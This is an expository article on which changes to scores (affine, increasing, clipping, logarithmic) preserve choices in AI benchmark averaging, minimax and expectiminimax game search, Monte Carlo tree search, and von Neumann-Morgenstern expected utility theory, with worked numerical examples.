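# Which changes to scores preserve choices under uncertainty, in AI benchmarks and rewards

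## What does it mean for a change of scores to preserve a choice?

People who compare chess moves, computer programs or AI models usually give each result a number and prefer the higher one, but they have some choice in how to express those numbers. An evaluator can report the share of correct answers or its logarithm, shift the scores so that a random guesser gets zero, cap them, square them or replace them with ranks. Some of these changes can never alter which option comes out best, while others can. Which changes are safe depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. Researchers have studied this question in two older fields, decision theory (how to choose under uncertainty) and measurement theory (what numbers can represent). In AI, it comes up whenever researchers build a leaderboard or design the reward that a system learns from.

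An option is whatever someone is choosing or ranking, such as a move, a model or a strategy. An outcome is one result that an option may produce, such as one game or one run. A score is the number attached to an outcome, and higher scores are better unless stated otherwise. When chance decides which outcome occurs, the option is a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An aggregation rule turns many scores into one verdict on an option. The mean is the most common such rule, and the minimum and the median are others.

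### Two models, three runs each

Suppose an evaluator runs two models three times each on a test that gives between 0 and 100 points. Model A gets 40, 50 and 60. Model B gets 10, 45 and 80. The evaluator treats the three runs of each model as equally likely and compares means. A's mean is 50 and B's is 45, so the evaluator chooses A.

Now the evaluator squares every score before averaging. A's mean becomes 2,567 and B's becomes 2,842, so B wins. But the six runs keep the same order, with 80 points still the best result and 10 points still the worst.

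A transformation preserves the choice if the same option comes first before and after it, and it preserves the ranking if the whole order stays the same. It can preserve the choice without preserving the ranking. If we add a model C that gets 44 points on every run, the mean scores are 50 for A, 45 for B and 44 for C. If the evaluator takes base-10 logarithms before averaging, the averages are 1.69 for A, 1.64 for C and 1.52 for B. A is still first, but C replaces B in second place.

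That difference matters less once the list of candidates can change. Without A, the swap between B and C changes the winner. So a transformation that keeps the winner in every possible pair of options also keeps every ranking. A transformation is safe for an aggregation rule when it preserves the choice for every possible set of scores. Keeping the same winner on one set of scores is little evidence of this, since the logarithm left A ahead of B only because of the particular numbers.

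### Increasing and positive affine transformations

An increasing transformation f keeps scores in the same strict order, so if x is above y, then f(x) is above f(y). A positive affine transformation, f(x) = ax + b with a above zero, multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same constant. Every positive affine transformation is increasing, but most increasing transformations are not affine. The table shows the average scores of A and B after several common changes to the scores of their runs.

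| Change to each score | Model A | Model B | Mean of A | Mean of B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 50, 60 | 10, 45, 80 | 50 | 45 | |
| Add 10 | 50, 60, 70 | 20, 55, 90 | 60 | 55 | Positive affine |
| Double | 80, 100, 120 | 20, 90, 160 | 100 | 90 | Positive affine |
| Square | 1,600, 2,500, 3,600 | 100, 2,025, 6,400 | 2,567 | 2,842 | Increasing, not affine |
| Base-10 logarithm | 1.60, 1.70, 1.78 | 1.00, 1.65, 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.52 | Increasing, not affine |
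| Rank among the six runs | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 6 | 3.67 | 3.33 | Increasing on these six scores, not affine |
| Raise anything below 50 to 50 | 50, 50, 60 | 50, 50, 80 | 53.3 | 60 | Neither: creates ties |

Positive affine changes preserve the order of two models' mean scores because the mean of ax + b is a times the old mean, plus b. Both means change by the same rule, so the higher one stays higher as long as a is positive. Multiplying by −1 would reverse the order.

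Some of the other entries come with conditions. Squaring is increasing only when no score is negative (−3 is below 2, but its square, 9, is above 4), and logarithms need scores above zero. A score's rank depends on the other scores. Adding a seventh run with 55 points would move the 60 from rank 5 to rank 6 and the 80 from rank 6 to rank 7, even though neither score would change.

Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit itself. It never puts a worse score above a better one, but it can make unequal scores equal, so it fails the strict definition. Coarse grading does the same. With a pass mark of 50, runs that score 51 and 99 both pass, and an evaluator who sees only the grades has to break the tie some other way.

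*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has, tries logarithms, square roots, ranks and log-odds as ways to prepare the data. The log-odds of a percentage s is log(s/(100 − s)). With natural logarithms, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. The scores stay in the same order, but the nine points between 90 and 99 now count for more than the forty points between 50 and 90. A score of exactly 0 or 100 would become infinite, so the method first clips scores slightly away from the ends. Stretching the scores this way is useful for prediction, where models bunch up near the floor of a hard test and the ceiling of an easy one, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should average the stretched scores to pick a winner.

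### When each option has one certain outcome

If every option leads to exactly one outcome, the mean, median and minimum of an option's scores all equal that outcome's score. Comparing options then means comparing single scores, so any increasing transformation preserves the whole ranking, including the choice. The transformation must be increasing, because if it fails to keep a higher score x above a lower score y, an option worth x and an option worth y will end up tied or reversed.

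Decision theorists call this case ordinal utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that an agent's preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by numbers exactly when they are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A). Only the order of the numbers matters, so someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam can score the three cities 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1.

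The same entry shows that a change of scores can keep outcomes in the same order and still reverse a choice under uncertainty. Suppose one prospect has an even chance of 2 or 4, and another has an even chance of 0 or 5. Their expected values are 3 and 2.5, so the first ranks higher. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, but the expected values become 3 and 5, and the second prospect now ranks higher. Comparing expected values therefore requires scores with meaningful spacing, which expected-utility theory obtains from preferences over lotteries.

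### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists also faced the problem of spacing. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle the matter by asking which transformations of a scale's values still let it serve its purpose, since the more transformations a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry.

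An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any increasing transformation. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) gives a more familiar one. If a hospital patient rates their pain at eight one day and four the next, we can conclude that the pain has decreased, but not that it has halved, or even that it has fallen by four units.

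An interval scale tolerates only positive affine transformations, and in return its differences mean something. Temperature in Celsius is the standard case. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86) the two steps are again equal. Ratios of the readings themselves mean nothing, because the zero is a convention: 20 is twice 10, but 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale has a true zero and tolerates only multiplication by a positive constant. Twenty kilograms is twice ten kilograms, and it remains so in pounds. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, where numbers serve as mere labels, like those on football shirts.)

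*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements in the same way. Leaderboard position is ordinal. Item response theory is a statistical method that infers ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and its ability scores would be interval measures. Training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio measures.

Many AI evaluations use grades whose type is less clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) mentions quality ratings from 1 to 5 and the grades "incorrect", "partially correct" and "fully correct", and warns that averaging such grades assumes the steps between them are equal, which they may not be. *Skewed Score* (2025), on language models that grade other models' answers, treats a grade from 1 to 10 as a coarse reading of a continuous hidden quality. It estimates the cutpoints, the points on the hidden scale where one grade changes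 to the next. If the cutpoints are unevenly spaced, moving from 6 to 7 may take much more improvement than moving from 7 to 8.

### Does the type of scale forbid the mean?

Stevens concluded from his classification that researchers should use only statistics whose meaning stays the same under the transformations that the scale allows. Medians suit ordinal data because the case in the middle of a distribution stays in the middle under any increasing transformation. Means require an interval scale, since the case at the mean stays at the mean only under affine transformations. On this view, if the points in the small evaluation above convey only an order, then the scores and their squares record the same six runs equally well, and "A has the higher mean" is a fact about how the runs were recorded.

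Stevens was not very strict about his own rule against averaging ordinal scores. He granted that psychologists did it all the time, and allowed it "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because the results were often fruitful.

Statisticians raised further objections to Stevens's scale types, which *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) collects. The best is that scale type depends on the question being asked and is not fixed in the data. At a raffle where guests received numbered tickets at the door, someone checking her ticket uses the winning number, 126, only as a label, while someone estimating attendance uses it as a count. Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that percentages fit none of Stevens's types, because adding an arbitrary constant can push them below 0 or above 100. This makes the types awkward to apply to AI benchmarks,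 where many scores are percentages. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) traces much of the dispute to rival ideas of what measurement is for. One school wants numbers to represent relations among real objects, as lengths represent how rods compare when laid side by side. Another accepts numbers that come from a well-defined procedure and predict something.

Researchers still disagree about when scores can be averaged. In research on search engines, a sharp dispute concerns reciprocal rank, which gives a results page 1 point if the first relevant document is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/3 if it is third. Dropping from first place to second therefore loses as much as dropping from second place to not appearing at all. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales*, hold that researchers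 should not compute means from measures that lack an interval scale. Moffat replies that uneven steps are fine if something outside the numbers justifies them. Academic ranks are ordinal, so an "average rank" is meaningless, but each rank has a salary, and the average salary of a group of professors is meaningful. Likewise, averaging reciprocal ranks is meaningful if users value a relevant document in second place half as much as one in first. In human-computer interaction, *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) still describes the disputes over ordinal data as inconclusive, though it reports broad agreement that researchers should not treat answers to a single survey question as evenly spaced.

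The two camps disagree less about the arithmetic than their tone suggests. Moffat concedes that a different mapping from grades to numbers can change the order of the averages, and asks only that people choose the mapping beforehand and for a reason. That seems right, because anyone who picks a winner by its mean has assumed how far apart the grades are, and should be able to explain where those distances came from.

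### Where averaging enters an evaluation

Evaluators first average over chance within a single test, because a model may answer differently on each run and the questions are a sample from a larger supply. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the evaluator usually computes the average error on the test data and uses it to estimate the expected error on new data of the same kind. The three runs of models A and B are a small example of this.

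A transformation's effect on the ranking can depend on whether it is applied before or after averaging. Squaring each run and then averaging put B ahead. Averaging first and then squaring gives 2,500 for A and 2,025 for B, so A stays ahead, because each model has a single number by the time we square it, as when outcomes are certain. Similarly, a leaderboard for one test cannot change the order by plotting the logarithm of each mean score, but it can by averaging the logarithms of the scores.

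An evaluator who combines several tests also averages scores, even for a model with no randomness. The benchmark in *WoW* (2025), a paper on models that generate video of physical scenes, transforms scores several times before averaging them. It clips each raw measurement to fixed limits, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, applies another order-preserving curve, and then takes weighted means over the measures. One measure is Fréchet video distance, which compares generated video with real video and is better when lower. The benchmark cuts it off at 2,000, so models at 2,100 and 3,000 both receive zero on the rescaled measure. On that measure alone, clipping can change the ranking only by creating ties. In the overall mean, it also limits how much a bad result on that measure can lower the mean of a model that does well on the others, so it can change which model wins.

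## Why can minimax search relabel its scores freely, and why does chance end this?

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead at the moves it could make, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. These form a game tree, whose branches are moves and whose end points, or leaves, are positions with a score. Minimax is the classic rule for choosing a move from the leaf scores. It applies to two-player games in which both players see the whole position and one player's gain is the other's loss, so each leaf needs only one score. The player called Max wants a high score, and the player called Min wants a low one.

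### Minimax on a small tree

*Game playing* (2010), a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, works through a tree in which Max has three moves and Min has three replies to each. The last two columns of the table repeat the search with every leaf score squared.

| Max's move | Scores after Min's replies | Value | Squared scores | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 12, 8 | 3 | 9, 144, 64 | 9 |
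| Second | 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 4, 16, 36 | 4 |
| Third | 14, 5, 2 | 2 | 196, 25, 4 | 4 |

Min moves second and picks the lowest score in each row. The first move is therefore worth 3 to Max and the others are worth 2 each, so Max plays the first. The third move could lead to 14, the best score in the tree, but Min would choose the 2 instead. With squared scores the values are 9, 4 and 4, so Max still plays the first move.

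Any other increasing transformation f also leaves the choice unchanged. If x is the largest of several scores, then f(x) is the largest of the transformed scores, because f keeps them in order. In symbols, max(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)) = f(max(x₁, …, xₖ)), and the same holds for the minimum.

We can prove by induction up the tree that a position with value v before the transformation has value f(v) after it. This is true of the leaves because we apply f there. Now consider a position whose children, the positions one move further on, all satisfy the claim. If Max is to move, its new value is max(f(v₁), …, f(vₖ)), which equals f(max(v₁, …, vₖ)), or f of its old value. If Min is to move, the same argument holds with min in place of max. The claim therefore holds for every position up to the root, where Max compares f(v₁), …, f(vₖ) instead of v₁, …, vₖ. Since f preserves both strict order and ties, the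 same moves are best.

The proof needs f to be strictly increasing. Clipping the scores at 2, for example, would make all three moves in the table tie.

The proof also assumes the same f at every leaf, but in real programs some leaves are finished games and others are unfinished positions. A chess position offers about 35 moves and a game lasts about 100 turns, so a program can't search to the end. It stops at some depth and estimates how good each unfinished position is with a formula called an evaluation function. In an example from Oregon State University's *Adversarial Search II*, a tic-tac-toe program scores a won game as 100, a lost game as −100 and two unfinished positions as 1 and 2. Adding 200 to the estimates alone would raise them to 201 and 202, and the program would then prefer either unfinished position to a win.

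Relabelling the counts that go into an evaluation can change which position scores higher, even when relabelling the finished score would not. The Maryland slides give a chess formula that counts 1 for each extra pawn and 3 for each extra knight, so being a knight ahead scores 3 and being two pawns ahead scores 2. If the counts are squared before they are weighted, the knight still scores 3 but the two pawns score 4, so being two pawns ahead now scores higher.

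A search related to minimax allows even freer relabeling in games with several players whose interests don't simply oppose each other. *Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games* (Weld, 2016) describes this search, in which every leaf holds one number per player and whoever is to move picks the branch with the best number for themselves. Because no step compares one player's numbers with another's, each player's scores can have their own increasing transformation without changing anyone's move.

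### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning speeds up minimax by skipping positions that can't affect the choice. In the tree above, the program first finds that the first move is worth 3. It then finds a reply to the second move that leads to 2 and skips the other two replies, because Min can already hold that move to 2 or less. It has to read all three replies to the third move (14, 5 and 2), so it reads seven of the nine leaves.

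The program keeps two thresholds, which *Alpha-Beta and Expectiminimax* (Hasegawa-Johnson, 2021) defines as alpha, the highest score that Max knows how to force Min to accept, and beta, the lowest score that Min knows how to force Max to accept. The program stops searching a position when its value crosses one of these thresholds. These tests only compare scores, so after an increasing transformation the program skips exactly the same positions. Programs also save time by searching the most promising moves first, which again uses only the order of the scores. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

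Some refinements of minimax search use the distances between scores. Lines of play that end just after the opponent's move tend to look worse than those that end just after one's own. According to the University of Maryland slides, programmers can correct for this by adding or subtracting a fixed "biasing factor". A correction of half a pawn makes sense only if the scores are in pawns. Squaring the evaluation and then adding the same half point changes the size of the correction relative to the scores, and may change the move.

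### Adding chance

Suppose Min, in the small tree above, picks one of the three replies at random. The first move is now worth the average of 3, 12 and 8, which is 7.67, and the third is worth 7. If we square the leaf scores, these averages become 72.3 and 75, so Max switches to the third move.

In games with dice, such averages are part of the tree. Between the players' moves are chance nodes, where a roll decides what happens next. The standard algorithm for these games is expectiminimax, which Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, trace to Michie (1966). It takes the maximum value where Max moves, the minimum where Min moves, and the probability-weighted average at chance nodes.

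A small example in the Maryland slides shows how relabelling can now change the move. Each of Max's two moves leads to a dice roll with two possible results, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The second pair of rows relabels the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 20, 30 and 400.

| Move and scoring | Score with probability 0.9 | Score with probability 0.1 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A, original | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
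| Move B, original | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Move A, relabelled | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Move B, relabelled | 1 | 400 | 40.9 |

The relabelling keeps the four scores in order, but the best move changes from A to B. Compared with B, A usually gives 2 instead of 1 but occasionally gives 3 instead of 4. A is better exactly when nine times the gap between the two lowest scores is larger than the gap between the two highest, and the order of the scores doesn't determine whether it is. These two quantities are 9 and 1 in the original scores, and 171 and 370 after the relabelling.

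The induction breaks at the chance node because averaging the transformed scores usually gives a different result from transforming the average. The two results are equal for a positive affine transformation, as with plain means, so the proof also holds for expectiminimax under such a transformation. Expected-utility theory explains why no other transformation preserves choices for every set of scores and probabilities.

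A game in lecture slides by Charikar and Sadigh (2019) shows how relabelling scores can change the best choice when averages matter, even if the scores stay in the same order. You choose one of three bins, another player takes a number from it, and you want that number to be high. Bin A holds −50 and 50, bin B holds 1 and 3, and bin C holds −5 and 15. If the other player is hostile, you should choose B, whose lowest number is 1. If the other player picks at random, you should choose C, which averages 5. Relabelling 50 as 100 keeps all six numbers in order but raises A's average to 25, making A the best choice against the random player. Relabelling 15 as 6 instead also keeps the order, but it lowers C's average to 0.5 and makes B the best choice. B remains the best choice against the hostile player under either relabelling.

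A programmer could keep the freedom to relabel scores by treating the dice as a hostile player and assuming the worst roll every time, but the program would then guard against disasters that almost never happen. Averaging can also fail when the opponent really is hostile. Weld reports a test with the video game Pac-Man, with five games in each condition. A Pac-Man that averaged over the ghosts' possible moves won all five games against ghosts that moved at random, but only one of five against ghosts that tried to minimise its score. A minimax Pac-Man won all its games against both. Five games are too few to show much about how well each method plays in general, but the choice between the minimum and the average should depend on how the other side behaves, and the freedom to relabel scores is a poor reason to pick either.

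Chance also affects pruning. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes Star1, a method for skipping results at chance nodes. Suppose a node has three equally likely results, all scores lie between −10 and 10, and the first result is worth 2. The node's value must then lie between (2 − 10 − 10)/3 = −6 and (2 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7.33. If Max already has an alternative worth 4, the program can't skip the other two results. If the second result is worth 0 or less, the upper limit falls to 4 or less, and the program can skip the third. These tests add and divide scores and depend on the assumed limits of −10 and 10. An increasing transformation that stretches the ends of the scale can therefore change which positions the program skips, even when it doesn't change the move.

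### Evaluation functions in chess and backgammon

A minimax chess program needs an evaluation function that puts positions in the right order. The unit can be pawns, hundredths of a pawn or the chance of winning, as long as better positions score higher.

Every turn in backgammon includes a roll of two dice. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a single turn has roughly 420 continuations. Programs can't search far ahead with that many, so they rely heavily on an evaluation function. They average its values, weighted by the probability of each roll, so the spacing between the values has to be right as well as their order.

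If only winning matters, the probability of winning has the right spacing, because the average of the winning chances after a roll, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the winning chance before it. Any positive affine transformation of this probability works too. The Maryland slides recommend an evaluation proportional to the expected payoff, and slides from UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) advise that "twice as big is twice as good". Both conditions are a little stricter than necessary, since adding 10 to every evaluation changes the ratios but not the choices.

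A program that scores positions with a curved function of the winning probability can rank every position correctly and still choose bad moves. Suppose one play leaves you with a 70% chance of winning whatever the dice show. Another leaves you with 99% after half of the rolls and 20% after the other half, which is 59.5% overall. A program that averages log-odds scores the first play 0.85 and the second 1.60, so it chooses the second and lowers its chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. UMass Amherst's *Adversarial Search Continued* (2011) lists non-linear functions of the winning probability among the cases where expected values could go wrong.

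TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that reached the level of the best human players, learned suitably spaced scores for positions from its own games. In the version that UMass Amherst describes, it received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 at all other times, with no discount for later rewards, so the expected total reward from a position is the probability of winning from it.

If a game can only end in a win or a loss, any two numbers will do for these outcomes as long as the win gets the higher one, because a positive affine transformation can turn 0 and 1 into any such pair. With a third outcome, the choice of numbers can matter. In backgammon, a win counts double if the loser hasn't removed any pieces from the board. Suppose one play wins 60% of the time, always singly, and another wins singly 35% of the time and doubly 20% of the time, and all losses are single. The first play is better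 for someone who only wants to win, but the second is better for someone who wants the most points on average, since its expected score is 0.3 points and the first play's is 0.2.

The UMass Amherst slides include a tic-tac-toe learner that scores a draw as 0, the same as a loss, so forcing a draw in a game it can no longer win doesn't improve its score.

Newer algorithms for dice games still depend on this spacing. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's search keeps the tree manageable by following only one sampled roll at a chance node in each pass, but it still computes the node's value as the probability-weighted average of the results below it. They tested it on eight games, including backgammon, and report better average performance than the main existing methods. The algorithm also marks moves that are certain to win and plays one whatever the other scores are, so this part doesn't depend on the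 scale.

### Players who randomise

Averages can matter even in a game without dice, because players may choose their moves at random. Suppose two players choose at the same time, one picking a row of the table below and the other a column. The number where they meet is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 |

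If the column player can predict the row, the row player always gets 0. The row player does better with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each choice. If the row player picks row 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is p when the opponent picks column 1 and 2(1 − p) when the opponent picks column 2. The row player wants the smaller of these to be as large as possible, which happens when they are equal. That gives p = 2/3 and a guaranteed expected payoff of 2/3.

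Relabeling the 2 as 10 keeps the order of the payoffs but changes the condition to p = 10(1 − p), so p = 10/11. The column player now has more reason to avoid column 2, so the row player has to make column 1 less attractive to them by picking the row with the large prize less often than before. Using the new probability in the original game would guarantee only 2/11 instead of 2/3.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has such a guaranteed value if players may randomise. When both players always know the full position and move in turn, each also has a best strategy that involves no randomising, so the problem doesn't arise in chess. It also doesn't arise in a simultaneous game if one payoff is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Both players can then settle on that payoff without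 randomising, and every increasing transformation preserves both properties.

### Programs that average playouts

In games like chess and Go, Monte Carlo tree search introduces averages through the way it estimates a position's value. In its basic form, the program follows promising moves down the tree, adds a new position and finishes the game with random moves. It records the result of this playout at every position along the way, and repeats the process many times. A position's value is the average result of the playouts that passed through it.

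Suppose ten playouts of move A all end in draws, while ten playouts of move B end in four wins and six losses. Under chess tournament scoring (1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw, 0 for a loss), A averages 0.5 and B 0.4. Under football league scoring (3, 1 and 0), A averages 1 and B 1.2. The program would prefer A under the first system and B under the second, even though both put win, draw and loss in the same order. In a game without chance, the scoring system matters less as the number of playouts grows, because the standard search concentrates on each side's best replies and its averages approach the minimax values, but programs have to move long before that happens.

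Even a positive affine transformation can alter this kind of search. The usual rule for choosing the next move to try adds a bonus to each move's average, so that the program keeps exploring moves it has rarely tried. The bonus is C√(ln N/n), where N is the number of playouts from the current position, n is the number that began with this move, and C is a constant, often √2. Suppose that after 100 playouts, one move averages 0.55 over 70 of them and another averages 0.45 over the other 30. With the bonuses, their totals are 0.91 and 1.00, so the program tries the second move next. If we multiply all results by 100 and leave C unchanged, the totals are 55.4 and 45.6, and it tries the first. To preserve the original choice, the programmer has to multiply C by 100 too.

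Programs might accept this dependence on scale because evaluations contain errors, which minimax ignores by treating each estimate as the true value. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng tested whether other rules use imperfect estimates better in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*. One rule treats evaluations as independent probabilities of a forced win. If Max has two continuations with probabilities of 0.5 each, the rule gives the position 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, since Max needs only one of them to work. It therefore prefers this position to one with a single continuation at 0.7. If we square the evaluations, the positions are worth 0.44 and 0.49, so the preference reverses. Minimax would prefer the position with the single continuation in both cases.

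Nau and colleagues also tried a compromise between the probability rule and minimax. At each search depth, they ran 1,600 pairs of games on simple invented board games, swapping which method moved first within each pair, and counted only the pairs in which one method won both games. On one class of games, searching eight moves deep, the compromise won 77% of these pairs against minimax and the probability rule won 69%. At three moves deep, the probability rule won only 44%. With another game and another evaluation function, both alternatives did somewhat worse than minimax, and the paper cites a student's finding that minimax was markedly better in Othello. The alternatives also can't use alpha-beta pruning, because every position's value affects the result, so they can't search as deeply in the same time.

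## Why does expected utility allow only shifts and positive rescaling?

Averaging over dice rolls or playouts gives sensible choices only if the scores have the right spacing. In 1944 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain that spacing from a person's preferences between lotteries. They also showed that the only changes that preserve every preference are shifting all the scores by the same amount and multiplying them all by the same positive number, alone or combined.

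### The axioms and the theorem

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't assume that people calculate such sums. They assumed that a person's preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives in roughly this form:

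- Completeness and transitivity: these are the two conditions for ordinal utility, now applied to lotteries.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

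The theorem has two parts. First, if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Second, these utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation, so we can get any other utilities that represent the same preferences by multiplying these by a positive constant and adding a constant.

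All of the axioms can be disputed, and Stefánsson reviews the arguments in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. People with intransitive preferences can lose money because they will pay a little for each trade in a series that leaves them with what they had at the start. Completeness is harder to defend, since it is unclear why a rational person needs a definite preference between lotteries they will never face. Continuity implies that you would risk your life for £10 if the risk were small enough. Many people deny that they would, but Stefánsson points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note.

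He also shows how to find a utility. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. We give apples a utility of 1 and citrus fruit a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between a banana for certain and a gamble that gives an apple with some probability and citrus fruit otherwise. If she is indifferent when the probability of an apple is 0.75, a banana has a utility of 0.75.

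Independence then lets us replace the banana with this gamble inside any larger lottery. An even chance of a banana or citrus fruit is as good to her as a 37.5% chance of an apple with citrus fruit otherwise, and 0.375 is also its expected utility. We can turn every lottery over the three fruits into a chance of an apple in this way, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher chance. (This step assumes that only the final probabilities matter to her, however many stages the gamble has. Stefánsson lists that as a fifth axiom.)

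### Why the transformation has to be a straight line

In *Expected Utility*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Denti (2015) proves the second part of the theorem with the same kind of gamble. Suppose three outcomes have utilities a < b < c. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of a + p(c − a). This equals b when p = (b − a)/(c − a), so at that probability the person is indifferent between the gamble and getting the middle outcome for certain.

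Now apply a transformation f to all the utilities. If the new numbers represent the same preferences, they must preserve this tie:

f(b) = f(a) + [(b − a)/(c − a)] × (f(c) − f(a)).

If b lies 30% of the way from a to c, then f(b) lies 30% of the way from f(a) to f(c). On a graph of f, the point for b is therefore on the straight line through the points for a and c. The same argument applies outside this range, because if d is above c, then c lies between a and d, so the points for a, c and d are also on one line. The whole graph is therefore a straight line, and it slopes upwards because f must keep c above a.

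A transformation that breaks one of these ties also reverses some strict preferences. Suppose the possible scores are 0, 25 and 100, and the chooser compares means. A certain 25 is then as good as a 25% chance of 100 (and otherwise 0). If we take square roots, the scores become 0, 5 and 10, and it takes a 50% chance of 100 to match a certain 25. Someone who averages the square roots will therefore choose a certain 25 over a 40% chance of 100, even though the gamble has a higher mean score of 40.

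A shift preserves choices only if it applies to every outcome, including the outcome in which nothing happens. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, an online post, shows how easy it is to forget this. Vanilla ice cream has a utility of 3, chocolate 8, and no ice cream 0. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth 4, so it is better than vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to each flavour but not to the outcome of no ice cream makes vanilla worth 7 and the gamble 6, so vanilla now seems better. Adding 4 to all three outcomes makes the gamble worth 8, so it remains the better choice. An evaluator makes the same mistake by adding points to every completed run while leaving crashed runs at zero.

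### Fewer lotteries leave more freedom

The proof relies on a lottery with exactly the right probability for every three scores. As Stefánsson notes, the theorem assumes a very large set of lotteries, containing every probability mixture of any two lotteries in it. With fewer lotteries to choose from, other transformations can also preserve choices.

Suppose option X always scores 5, and option Y scores 0 or 9 with equal chance. X is better because its mean is 5 and Y's is 4.5. After any increasing transformation, we can shift and rescale the scores so that 0 and 9 return to their original values. Y's mean is then 4.5 again, so X stays ahead if its new score is above 4.5. Taking square roots moves X's score to 6.7, which keeps X ahead, but squaring moves it to 2.8, which puts Y ahead.

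A third option, Z, scores 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 5.4, so it should rank above X. To keep the order of all three options, the transformation has to put the 5 between 4.5 and 5.4, which rules out the square root. Each further gamble between 0 and 9 can narrow this range. If gambles with every probability are available, the 5 has to stay at 5.

If scores can take any value, even two equally likely runs per model are enough to rule out every transformation except shifts and positive rescaling. A model that scores x and y on two runs has the same mean as a model that scores (x + y)/2 on both. A transformation that preserves all such ties must send the midpoint of any two scores to the midpoint of their new values, and the only increasing functions that do this are straight lines.

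Like games that can only be won or lost, pass and fail grades have only two outcomes, so every relabelling that keeps a pass above a fail is positive affine. An evaluator who averages these grades over a fixed set of questions will therefore rank models the same way whichever two numbers they use, as long as a pass gets the higher one.

This exception covers the grades of individual answers. The share of questions a model passes can take many values, and the spacing between those values matters if the evaluator then averages the shares.

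### Transforming before or after averaging

With X and Y, as with models A and B earlier, the result of squaring depends on whether we do it before or after averaging. If we square each score and then average, X gets 25 and Y gets (0 + 81)/2 = 40.5, so Y wins. If we average first and then square, X gets 25 and Y gets 4.5² = 20.25, so X wins. For the same reason, we could report the cube of every option's expected utility without changing any choice, but cubing the utilities of the outcomes before averaging could change which option we choose.

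The two results for Y differ because of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, which curves upwards like the square, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The inequality reverses for a concave function, such as the square root or the logarithm. With squares, the gap is exactly the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Both of Y's scores are 4.5 away from its mean, so its variance is 20.25. Adding this to the squared mean, also 20.25, gives a mean square of 40.5. Averaging squares therefore rewards variability as well as a high mean.

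A positive affine change is guaranteed to preserve choices only if it applies to the numbers being averaged. Suppose an evaluator averages the square roots of scores and compares X, which always scores 5, with an option that scores 0 or 12 with equal chance. The averages are 2.24 for X and 1.73 for the other option, so the evaluator prefers X. Adding 100 to the raw scores changes the averages to 10.25 and 10.29, and the evaluator then prefers the other option. Adding 100 to the square roots instead would raise both averages by 100 and leave X ahead.

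### Attitudes to risk

Economists use the curvature of a utility function to describe attitudes to risk. In Stefánsson's example, someone can accept or refuse an even chance of winning or losing £5,000. The average gain is zero, so someone who is risk-neutral about money doesn't mind either way. Someone with a concave utility function refuses, because losing £5,000 would lower their utility more than winning £5,000 would raise it, while someone with a convex function accepts. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used a utility function that is convex for small sums and concave for large ones to explain why the same people gamble in casinos and insure their houses.

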